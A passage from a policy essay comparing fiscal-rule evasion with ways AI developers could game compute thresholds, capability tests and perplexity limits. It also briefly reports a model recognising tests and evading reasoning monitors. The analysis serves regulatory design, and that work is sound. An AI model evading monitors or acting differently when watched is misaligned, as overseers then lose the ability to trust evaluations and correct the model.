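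The one weak point in the EU's count is that it may exclude training after release. A recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble describes the total as including compute used to enhance a model "prior to deployment". If the provider in the example released its model between the two runs, a literal reading would count only the 6 × 10^24 from the first run. However, the Commission's guidelines treat all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, and the Act's main text refers to cumulative training compute without mentioning release. The Commission's reading seems better, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

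To restart the count, the provider would have to pre-train a new model from scratch, because the Commission adds the compute that produced the old model's weights if the provider reuses them. This would be substitution, since the provider would have two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, both less capable than one trained with the full 1.2 × 10^25.

Even when compute is counted cumulatively, a developer can delay regulation by deciding late to continue training. Under California's intention test, a developer could start a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP with no firm plan to continue, then add 4 × 10^25 after seeing the results. It would become a frontier developer only when it started the second stage. Developers near a threshold would therefore probably prefer to commit compute in stages, although many would do so anyway to avoid wasting money on a disappointing model. Internal planning documents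 would be the best evidence of a developer's reason.

### Fixed dates in the AI laws

Some AI rules depend on the calendar, and these most resemble the fiscal cases. Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while providers of later models had to comply immediately. Releasing a model on 1 August 2025 instead of 3 August therefore gave its provider two more years.

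Since the Commission treats a provider's later changes as part of the same model, updates to an older model appear to keep the 2027 deadline. This gives providers a reason to keep improving older models instead of pre-training new ones. The Commission could not impose fines on anyone until 2 August 2026, which reduced the advantage in the first year. The advantage also ends in August 2027, so it should affect only a few release decisions.

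California's $500 million revenue test is an annual limit like the deficit rule, because it applies to revenue from the preceding calendar year (Carnegie Endowment 2025). A developer heading for $510 million in 2026 could postpone $20 million of work until January, report $490 million and avoid the large developer's duties throughout 2027. A fast-growing company would probably exceed $500 million in 2027 by too much to do this again.

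The test's built-in delay matters more than any such manoeuvre. A developer with revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028, even if it postponed nothing.

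## Relabelling spending and relabelling compute

A government can lower its reported deficit without involving another body or another year, because fiscal rules count only some kinds of payment. For example, if a government sells an office building for €1 billion, statisticians treat the sale as negative investment and the deficit falls by €1 billion. If it sells €1 billion of shares in a state company, the deficit does not change, as von Hagen and Wolff explain. The government gets the same cash either way and gives up property of the same value.

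### The capital-injection test

Payments to state-owned companies are harder to classify, because they count as share purchases if the government expects a market return and as transfers if they cover recurring losses. The government has to declare a lasting economic interest in the company to record a purchase.

Suppose a state railway loses €500 million a year and the transport ministry gives it €2 billion. At a market return of 5%, the railway would need to earn €100 million a year on that money, so its yearly result would have to improve by €600 million. The ministry can write a business plan that predicts this improvement, and its officials may even believe it. If the losses continue, the money runs out after four years and the ministry has to pay again. That second payment is the best evidence that the first was a subsidy, but it comes only after four annual budgets have passed.

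Von Hagen and Wolff call capital injections an important tool for hiding deficits. They base this on how the accounting works and on their judgement that outsiders can rarely check it. They do not estimate how many injections governments mislabelled, and their statistical results cover the whole stock-flow adjustment rather than injections separately.

EU accounting rules now rely less on the ministry's expectations. A payment that covers accumulated losses generally counts as a transfer, whatever return the ministry hopes for. If private investors put in money on the same terms, that is good evidence of a real investment. Under these rules, the railway's past accounts would mostly settle how to classify the payment before anyone looked at the business plan.

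### Investment budgets

Many American states keep separate budgets for current spending and investment. Strauch found that constitutional spending limits moved expenditure from the current budget, which was limited, to the investment budget, which was not. The boundary between the two is unclear even to honest accountants. Filling potholes is current spending and rebuilding a road is investment, but resurfacing could be either. A state with $10.1 billion of current spending and a limit of $10 billion could comply by reclassifying $100 million of resurfacing as investment.

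Such a limit can also distort real decisions. A state that has no room for repairs under the limit may let a road decay until it needs rebuilding, which costs more but is exempt from it. Taxpayers would then be worse off even though the accounts were accurate.

Legislators often deliberately exempt investment from fiscal rules, on the grounds that future taxpayers will use what is built and should help pay for it. Germany did this on a large scale in March 2025, when parliament amended the constitution to exempt two kinds of spending from the debt brake.

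The first exemption covers defence and related spending above 1% of GDP. The category includes civil protection, the intelligence services, the security of information systems and aid to countries under unlawful attack. Once the total is above 1%, further spending in the category does not count against the government's ordinary borrowing allowance. A ministry that replaces old computers therefore has a reason to describe the project as cybersecurity, and the description might be partly true.

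The amendment also allowed a €500 billion fund for additional investment in infrastructure and climate neutrality over twelve years. Under the constitution, the investment counts as additional if the ordinary federal budget contains an adequate share of investment, and the law that set up the fund put that share at 10%.

The fund could replace ordinary spending without breaking this condition. Suppose, for example, that the government planned a budget of €500 billion, including €56 billion of investment. It then moves €6 billion of railway projects into the fund and spends the freed €6 billion on pensions. The ordinary budget still contains €50 billion of investment, exactly 10%. The fund pays for real railways, so no label is false, but the country gets no more investment than it would have had without the fund.

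Estimates of how much ordinary spending the fund replaced depend on the comparison. If the government invested €52 billion the year before, total investment has risen by €4 billion, so €2 billion of the fund's €6 billion replaced ordinary spending. Compared with the original plan of €56 billion, all €6 billion did. An auditor who inspected only the fund's invoices would find nothing wrong in either case.

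Both exemptions apply only to Germany's own limit. The EU's deficit and debt figures for Germany still include borrowing for projects relabelled to escape the debt brake.

### The Senate's baseline

Labelling can also determine whether a cost counts as new. The United States Senate can pass some budget bills by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, but such a bill may not increase deficits beyond the period it covers, usually ten years. In 2025, Senate Republicans wanted to make permanent some 2017 tax cuts due to expire at the end of 2025.

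The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, normally compares a bill with current law. Under current law, taxes would have risen when the cuts expired, so extending the cuts added to the deficit. Senate Republicans instead used a "current policy" baseline, which assumed that the cuts would continue. This made the cost of the extension zero, but did not change how much the Treasury would have to borrow. Measured against current law, the office put the cost of the whole enacted bill at about $3.4 trillion over ten years.

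Supporters reasonably argued that the official baseline already assumes some large spending programmes will continue after they expire. The objection is that the 2017 bill looked cheaper because the cuts were temporary. If Congress leaves the later years out of the estimate when it passes a temporary cut and then treats the extension as free, no estimate ever includes the cost of those years.

A similar problem would arise if a future AI law required developers to cut some category of computation by a percentage of its previous level. Developers would gain by classifying as much computation as possible in that category before the law took effect.

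### Which computation counts

An AI developer uses computation for much more than the initial training on large amounts of text. It also fine-tunes the model, runs experiments that it may abandon, tests the result and runs the finished model for users (inference). An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) lists several kinds of computation that providers need not count. California and New York share a definition, which is a single sentence in AGORA's copy of the Californian statute. The table gives a plain reading of both texts.

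| Computation | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass training | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counted | Counted |
| Experiments that only teach researchers something | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | Not counted | Not mentioned |
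| Repeating calculations to save memory | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Running the finished model for users | Not counted | Not mentioned |

Some of these categories leave little room for argument. During training, a computer normally stores the intermediate results of each forward pass, the step in which the model processes its input, because it needs them to adjust the model afterwards. If memory is short, it can discard them and calculate them again. A forward pass is roughly a third of the arithmetic in a training step, so repeating all of it adds about a third to the total. A provider whose chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations could deduct 3 × 10^24 and report 9 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. An inspector could confirm the deduction from the training code.

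Developers also can't get under a threshold by changing the type of arithmetic they use. California counts integer as well as floating-point operations, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

Failed experiments are a harder case, because a provider must count the compute used to generate private training data that it later discards, but not the compute used in failed experiments in generating data.

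Suppose a provider uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model. It also generates five batches of data at 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and uses only one.

| Description of the four unused batches | Counted total |
|---|---|
| Discarded data | 5 + 10 = 15, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Failed experiments | 5 + 2 = 7, or 7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The EU threshold lies between the two. The correct answer depends on whether the provider chose one batch from a pool of five or abandoned four methods that did not work. The chips did the same arithmetic in both cases, so an inspector would need the researchers' plans and messages from the time to tell which happened.

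Exploratory research is easier to police than it first appears. A provider might train a trial model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and then a final model with 8 × 10^24. If it starts the final run from the trial model's weights, it must count both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. If it takes only a better method from the trial, it counts 8 × 10^24. Engineers can check whether one model inherited weights from another, so classifying the compute doesn't depend on anyone's explanation of why the trial took place.

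The exemption for research applies where computation improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That wording may not remain workable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of the process of building their successors. If an AI agent runs the experiments, interprets them and rewrites the training method, no human has learnt the lesson, so a literal reading would require the provider to count the computation used in the experiments. A provider could keep that computation out of the total with very little effort by having an employee read a summary first.

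The American laws settle almost none of these points. A developer could plausibly argue that an abandoned experiment is not part of the "original training run", and a regulator could argue that it is if the experiment produced data for that run. New York is better placed than California to clarify this without new legislation. Cooley reports that New York's new AI office has broad power to make rules and can consider additional reporting requirements, while the agency that administers California's law has no similar power.

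### Inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order and the UK's code of practice for frontier AI, and found that training compute triggers the obligations in all three, while inference compute does not. The sample is small, and it includes a revoked order and a code without statutory force. But the finding also fits the state laws, whose definitions cover only training and later modifications.

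The laws can still cover what happens after training. California requires large developers to assess the risks of using their frontier models internally, which is inference, although training compute determines who has this duty.

Developers can get better answers from the same model by running it longer, for example by having it reason through more steps or produce many answers and choose the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if this trade-off were possible, a model could match one above the American threshold with a hundredth of the training compute.

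This exchange is less appealing the more a model is used, because the developer trains it once but needs the extra inference compute for every answer. Suppose a normal answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP and the smaller training run makes each answer take 100 times as much. The developer saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training but uses about 2 × 10^16 more per answer, so the saving is gone after about five billion answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number within days or weeks, but a company that wanted a model for a few thousand difficult research problems would stay far below it.

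The exchange is therefore most attractive for models that few people use, and some of the most serious risks can arise from only a few uses. The exchange is a substitution, so nothing in the developer's records would be false.

Adding inference to the thresholds would create another problem, because a model's total inference compute depends mainly on its popularity. A weak but popular model could cross a threshold that a much more capable but rarely used model never reached. A limit on the compute used for each answer would track ability better, but it would require records of how the developer runs the model. Ansari finds that fifteen of twenty mechanisms for governing inference already have commercial technology behind them, but that they work only if the company running the model cooperates. Developers trying to stay under a limit are the least likely to cooperate.

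### Capabilities compute

In November 2026 several writers proposed limiting the computation that companies use to make AI more capable, without limiting other uses. Companies would then gain far more from how they categorise their compute than they do under today's laws. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computation, sort it into categories and publish the result. They define "capabilities" compute as any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety.

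In the post that introduced the proposal, Larsen and Dean suggest capping capabilities research and development at 15% of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI research by AI systems speeds up dramatically. They have little confidence in any single detail. Their example of a company before and after a reallocation, with a somewhat looser limit of 20%, looks like this:

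| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that also feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

Most of the freed compute goes to customers, who are outside the company and whose payments leave a record that they received the service. No such record exists for the increase in other research from 4% to 11%. If half of that 11% were really capabilities work, the true capabilities share would be 25.5% instead of 20%. The published totals would be the same whether the company had hired safety researchers or renamed existing projects, so they have the same weakness as the state budgets that Strauch studied.

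A team that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably can fairly describe its work as either safety research or product improvement. Dean and Larsen note that misclassification can happen without explicit deception, and they include it among the attacks that worry them most. They recommend that a company's reports expressly deny such misclassification.

They judge that their basic method, in which companies log and classify workloads and an auditor checks the results, is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. With stronger audits, they estimate that the error could be held to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the cap. If that 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could really use 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. If it is a share of the reported figure, the company could use only 15.9%.

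Because the proposed cap is a percentage, a company could also lawfully do more capabilities work by buying more chips. With 100,000 chips, it could use 15,000 for capabilities. If it bought another 100,000 to serve customers, its allowance would rise to 30,000.

### Errors of over-inclusion

Westover and Sheffield (2026) discuss where to put the boundary in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*. They want a definition that would slow progress if companies cut the compute it covers, that still works when companies reframe their activities to avoid it, and that experts can apply without much disagreement. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all these aims, but Westover and Sheffield leave some work out so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and outsiders can keep using the models. They argue that outside access spreads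 power, as well as information about what the models can do.

They exempt what they call narrow safety activities and narrow product development, but would drop one or both exemptions if these activities prove hard to judge. They also pay little attention to activities that use little computation, since a mistake there would hardly affect the total.

In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exempt work that speeds up AI. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and a cap of 15 on capabilities work, and an auditor cannot classify a project that uses 5. If the auditor wrongly counts it, the company loses 5 units of harmless work. If the auditor wrongly exempts it, the company can use 20 units for capabilities, a third more than the cap allows.

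Another reason to prefer a strict default is that it offsets some of the pressure to classify projects as exempt. A company that wants more room will present every doubtful project as exempt, so nearly all its mistakes will favour exemption, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

Over-inclusion penalizes safety research that also makes models more capable. A company at its cap would have to give up one unit of ordinary capabilities work for each unit of such research, and under competition it might well drop the research. Over-inclusion is therefore easier to defend for a temporary cap than for a permanent one.

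### Categories that depend on purpose

The fiscal cases suggest that developers will relabel compute most readily where its category depends on why they used it. This is an inference, based mainly on how little effort relabelling takes. A ministry can move revenue into another year only if someone agrees to pay early, and it can keep borrowing out of its accounts only if another body takes out the loan. It can change the recorded purpose of a payment just by rewriting the description.

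The capital-injection rule mostly fits this prediction. Its original form depended on the government's intentions, and von Hagen and Wolff found that it was very difficult to enforce. The later version gives more weight to past losses and the behaviour of private investors, which outsiders can check. But there is little evidence that relying on intentions was the main weakness, because no study in this literature compared the rate of mislabelling under the two versions.

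Governments can also get around rules based on observable facts by designing a transaction to satisfy them exactly, as negotiators can with the risk test for public-private partnerships. A test of purpose can catch an artificial arrangement even if it satisfies every specific condition.

Germany's Constitutional Court applied such a purpose test in 2023, when it rejected the claimed link between the €60 billion and the pandemic. The test worked because the government had to justify the exemption, and because opposition members of parliament brought the case before an independent court. A ministry that declares an expected return on its railway has a much easier task, because the statistician has to prove it wrong.

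For compute, this favours counting a project unless the developer shows that it should be exempt, which is close to what Westover and Sheffield recommend. It also suggests looking for relabelling under the EU's current rules at the boundary between failed experiments and discarded data, and in evaluations, which the guidelines exempt only if they are "purely diagnostic". If a developer trains its model on transcripts from an evaluation, the exemption should no longer apply. Dean and Larsen's proposed logs would record whether the output of each inference job feeds into training, so the classification could depend on where the data went rather than on the developer's motive.

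Today's laws give developers only a modest reason to exploit these boundaries, but under a cap, every relabelled project would free compute for a stronger model. Figures from before any cap would help detect relabelling. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its compute allocation and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. It expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together, so a jump in "safety" compute then would not prove evasion. A jump without new safety staff, tools or findings to explain it would be more suspicious.

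Another approach is to limit which models a company may use instead of what it may use them for. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a cap on capabilities compute with a rule requiring companies to use models several months old for AI research. They rate the cap as similarly good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

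If the delay applied only to AI research, staff could still use the newest model and call the work product development. A delay that covered every use, including by customers, would prevent this relabelling, but it would also keep useful models from the public. If the delay depended on a model's capability rather than its age, the regulator would also need a reliable way to measure capability.

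## Limits on estimates: structural deficits and AI capability tests

A recession can push a government over a 3% deficit limit without any change in its policies. To avoid forcing cuts at such times, some countries instead limit the structural deficit, which is the deficit the government would have if the economy were producing its normal output. Statisticians can add up the actual deficit from records of payments, but they can only estimate normal output. A government that wants to spend more can therefore raise its estimate of normal output, which lowers the structural deficit, without mislabeling any spending.

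### How an estimate turns a breach into compliance

Take a country that produces €400 billion in a weak year and has a deficit of 2.5% of GDP. Its rule allows a structural deficit of at most 1%. Economists commonly assume that each 1% of missing output adds about half a point to a European government's deficit, so:

structural deficit = actual deficit − 0.5 × missing output

| Estimate of normal output | Missing output, % of GDP | Structural deficit | Within the 1% limit? |
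|---|---|---|---|
| €404 billion | 1 | 2.0% | No |
| €408 billion | 2 | 1.5% | No |
| €412 billion | 3 | 1.0% | Yes |

Spending, taxes and actual output are identical in all three rows. The government has to find €2 billion of cuts or new taxes if officials settle on an estimate of €408 billion, but none if they settle on €412 billion.

Honest economists could easily disagree by 1% about normal output. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, consider the structural and cyclical parts of a deficit very hard to separate, even in retrospect. Their measure of normal output uses data from later years, which a finance ministry doesn't have when it writes a budget. They also note that a government whose forecast fails can blame the overshoot on a weak economy, and nobody can prove otherwise.

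### Forecasts by euro governments

The EU's 3% limit applies to the actual deficit, which leaves less to interpretation. But governments also have to send the European Commission deficit forecasts, and a government above the limit can hope to postpone a reprimand by forecasting a quick return below it.

Frankel and Schreger compared official forecasts with outcomes in 24 countries, 17 of them European. The table shows how overoptimistic the forecasts were on average, in percentage points of GDP.

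| Forecast for | All 24 countries | 17 European countries |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Two years ahead | 0.93 | 1.29 |
| Three years ahead | 1.90 | 2.4 |

Before the 2008 financial crisis, euro governments only once forecast a deficit above the 3% limit two years ahead. Their actual deficits showed no similar drop in frequency at 3%. From 1999 to 2007, they breached the limit more often than other European governments, even though they forecast breaches less often.

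The difference was largest among governments already over the limit. When deficits were above 3% of GDP, euro members' forecasts for the following year were too optimistic by over 1.7 points of GDP more than non-members' forecasts. For two years ahead, the difference was over 2 points. The comparison allows for the state of the economy, the size of the deficit and shocks that hit every country in the same year. Euro membership alone made no significant difference.

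The regressions can't establish that the 3% line itself caused the optimism. When Frankel and Schreger let the effect of a deficit's size differ between euro members and other countries, the extra effect of being over 3% shrank to 0.2 points at the one-year horizon and was no longer significant. The safer conclusion is that euro governments with large deficits were unusually optimistic. The regression estimates also partly reflect how hard the 2009 crisis hit these countries, although the link between large euro-area deficits and optimism also appears in data that stop in 2007.

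Some of the optimism was probably sincere. Governments across Europe assumed that booms would last, and for each 1% by which output was above trend, their forecasts for the next year were 0.6 points too optimistic. A forecast doesn't show whether the forecaster believed the boom would last or only pretended to, because the number would be the same either way.

Government forecasts were more accurate where an independent institution also published forecasts. Among euro governments above the limit, the bias was 2.7 points smaller in forecasts one year ahead and 2.8 points smaller two years ahead. No EU government had a legal duty to use the independent figures, so any effect must have come from officials having to defend their forecasts against a rival one. Frankel and Schreger caution that countries that care about honest forecasts may be the ones that set up such institutions.

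### Chile's expert panels

Chile went further and took the main estimates away from the government. *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality* (Frankel, 2011) describes the structural budget rule Chile adopted in the early 2000s. The government first set a target surplus of 1% of GDP, then lowered it to 0.5% in 2007 and to zero in 2009. It may miss the target only to the extent that output is below trend or the price of copper, Chile's main export, is below its expected ten-year average. One panel of experts estimates trend output every year, and another, with members from mining companies, finance, research centres and universities, estimates the copper price. A fixed procedure then converts their estimates into a structural balance, and the government adjusts its spending to fit.

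Suppose copper brings in 5% of GDP at today's price and would bring in 3% at the panel's price. With a target of zero, the government has to save the other 2%. If the finance minister could declare half of the price rise permanent, the government could immediately spend another 1% of GDP.

During the copper boom of 2003–2008, the panel judged most of the price rise temporary, and the government ran a surplus of almost 9% of GDP at the peak, despite strong public pressure to spend the money. Copper prices then fell, and the government used its savings to increase spending in the recession. Some of the credit belongs to the ministers of the time, who saved more than the rule required.

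Chile's later record is worse. The country's independent fiscal council, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, reports in *Informe sobre desviaciones de las metas de Balance Estructural* (2025) that governments have missed their original targets in 13 of the 23 years since 2001, but missed the targets as later amended in only eight. The council criticises governments' habit of changing targets that become hard to meet.

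The panels also leave some estimates to the government, including revenue forecasts. In 2024 the structural deficit was 3.2% of GDP against a target of 1.9%, mainly because revenue fell short of the budget office's forecast. A measure to bring capital home from abroad raised only 15.6% of what the Finance Ministry had predicted. The council checks that officials calculate the structural balance correctly, but it has no mandate to assess the methods behind the ministry's revenue forecasts. In 2025 the government loosened its target from a deficit of 1.1% to 1.6%, and the outcome was 3.7% (Torres 2026).

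A proposed change of method shows how much else depends on the formula. The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026) gives both versions:

| Structural deficit, % of GDP | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Current method | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Proposed method | 3.1 | 2.8 |

The current method shows no improvement between the two years, while the proposed method shows an improvement of 0.3 points. The proposed method may well be better, and switching to it doesn't produce compliance, because the ministry also used it to set the 2026 target of 2.6%. But voters who compare 3.7% under the current method with 2.8% under the proposed one would see a cut of 0.9 points, which neither method shows.

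### Capability tests as estimates

A capability threshold applies when an AI model reaches a set level of measured ability, such as the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack. Like normal output, this ability can't be observed directly, so testers give the model tasks and infer its ability from the results.

Even a score that combines a model's results on many tests comes with a range. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses such a score and puts Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38. If a law had set a threshold at 155, the model's best estimate would have been below it and the top of its range above it. That threshold would also be hard to justify because, as the forum post *General capability* argues, the distances between scores depend on modelling assumptions. Ten points at one end of the scale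 needn't represent the same gain in ability as ten points at the other.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. The invented figures below are for a test of 50 tasks with a threshold of 50%.

| Testing effort | Tasks solved | Share | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 17 | 34% | No |
| One attempt, with software tools | 23 | 46% | No |
| Ten attempts, with tools and better instructions | 28 | 56% | Yes |

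A company with a reason to stay below the threshold could stop testing at the second row and report an accurate result. It might do so innocently, because more testing costs money and delays the release.

If a company gives outside testers only limited access, a model that refuses a dangerous request gets the same score as one that can't fulfil it. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about a model that Anthropic released in 2024, infers that the British government's testers had only shallow access to it. DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down its safety filters or switch them off. The post also warns that users have far more time than testers and can use techniques invented after the testing. Economists revise their estimates of normal output both up and down, but later techniques mostly show that a model can do more than testers thought.

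Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a review, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this than before, and tests in which the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Recognising a test doesn't mean that the model underperformed on it, but it makes a low score harder to interpret, because the model might behave differently outside the test. Fiscal rules don't have this problem, since an economy doesn't behave differently when statisticians measure it.

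### A limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). This measure depends much less on the tester's effort. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. The measure applies to the model after pre-training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions.

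Pachocki suggested that companies adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he said he expected major new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but did not know what they would be.

OpenAI also published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation organisation METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. The loss would take almost a year to fall from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier pace and about seven weeks at the recent pace. A limit in this range would be sensitive to small changes, because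 a model's loss would rise by 0.02 if it gave the correct tokens 2% less probability on average.

Comparing companies requires an adjustment, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Consider two models that predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 91:

| Model | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per word |
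|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| B | 180 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Model B appears far more advanced when measured per token, but measuring per word removes the difference. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments weren't hard and that the post wasn't a specific proposal.

The more serious objection is that the loss leaves out everything after pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pre-training. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would hardly have affected that progress.

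Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises them:

- **Loss misses reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
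- **Developers can game it.** A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable, at almost no cost.
- **It would shift effort.** Companies would put more work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

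The shift of effort would be substitution, as when American states subject to a limit on current spending moved spending into investment budgets. Here it could make the regulated activity more dangerous. Kaplan proposes also tracking other things, including the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what regulators worry about, but all of them are estimates that depend on testers' effort.

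Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, reached a more favourable verdict two days before Kaplan's reply, but agreed that companies could game the measure. In their deliberately crude example, a model always gives the letter Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite however capable it is. Auditors would notice that, but might struggle to decide whether an unusual tokenizer or training objective was a trick or a real design choice. They would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

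Larsen and colleagues also worried that companies would keep improving their methods under a limit without using them. Progress could then jump if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. They still supported a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party administered it, because it would slow companies down and others could improve the limit later. They ranked it below other proposals for slowing AI.

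### Companies that set their own thresholds

Most capability thresholds now in use are ones that AI companies set for themselves. Their safety frameworks describe abilities that would require stronger safeguards, and the companies have repeatedly revised these frameworks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion as a risk category. The company removed it in April 2025, arguing that its usage policies and rules for model behaviour were a better way to handle the risk. The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor.

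In October 2024, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy to require repeat tests after six months of improvements to a model instead of three, to avoid rushed testing. It also disclosed that it had replaced a test named in the policy with one it considered stronger, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace.

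Anthropic did not always judge in its own favour. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, though it had not confirmed this.

Each of these reasons is plausible, and a regulator would have trouble showing that any was a pretext. The reasons a finance minister gives for amending a fiscal target are also plausible, and it is just as hard to show that they are pretexts. California's law now requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, which makes any loosening visible but doesn't prevent it.

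METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows the limits of such a judgement when an outsider makes it. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was the same, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

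An auditor may agree with a company's conclusion but doubt its method. This is a problem because the conclusion depends on the models staying limited, so it could become false without any of the company's tests detecting the change.

### Easy to check or close to the risk

A compute count is much easier to check than a capability test. Two auditors with the same training logs might disagree about which work counts, but they would usually reach similar totals. If they followed the same instructions for a capability test, they could still get different results because one had more time or better tools. But compute is a poor guide to capability, so even an accurate count can mislead regulators about risk.

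Governments have faced a similar choice between limiting the actual deficit and limiting the structural deficit, and neither limit solved the problem alone. The 3% limit on the actual deficit is easy to check after the year ends, but euro governments could still use optimistic forecasts to put off hard decisions. Compute laws have a milder version of this weakness, because the EU's advance notice and California's intention test both rely on a developer's plans. A false compute forecast comes to light within months, when the training run ends and the total is logged, but a false estimate of a model's ability may go unnoticed until someone misuses the model.

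Chile's experience suggests that rules based on estimates work better when the estimates come from people who don't benefit from the result and a fixed procedure determines what follows. Applying this to AI is an inference, and its obvious weakness is that the copper panel works from a price anyone can look up, whereas outside testers can examine only what a developer shows them. Independent testers would therefore be of little use without a right of access to the model, including versions with the safety filters switched off. They would also need some say over the threshold and the choice of tests, since Chilean governments kept control of their targets and revenue forecasts and still missed the targets.

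Using both compute thresholds and capability tests would limit the damage from errors in either. A compute threshold could determine which models must undergo independent testing, and the test results could determine which safeguards they need. A developer above the threshold couldn't avoid testing by giving a low estimate of its own model's capabilities. Models below the threshold would still need another route to testing, such as the European Commission's power to designate them.

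Regulators would also have to decide how to classify a model when the range of its test result straddles the threshold. The better default is to treat the model as having crossed, since inadequate testing nearly always makes a model look weaker than it is. At the imagined threshold of 155, Gemini 3 Pro would then have needed the extra safeguards, although its best estimate was one point lower. This default would also give the developer a reason to test more thoroughly, to try to narrow the range.

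## False figures and the power to check them

A government can also skip the accounting devices and report a false number. Greece is the best-known case. In April 2009 its government forecast a deficit of 3.7% of GDP for that year, and in November 2010 Eurostat accepted a figure of 15.4%. By then Eurostat had been questioning Greek statistics for more than six years.

### Greece before 2009

When Greece was about to join the euro, an official report of May 2000 put its 1999 deficit at 1.6% of GDP. Revisions eventually raised the figure to 5.8%, according to *The Greek data crises*, so Greece never met the deficit limit for membership.

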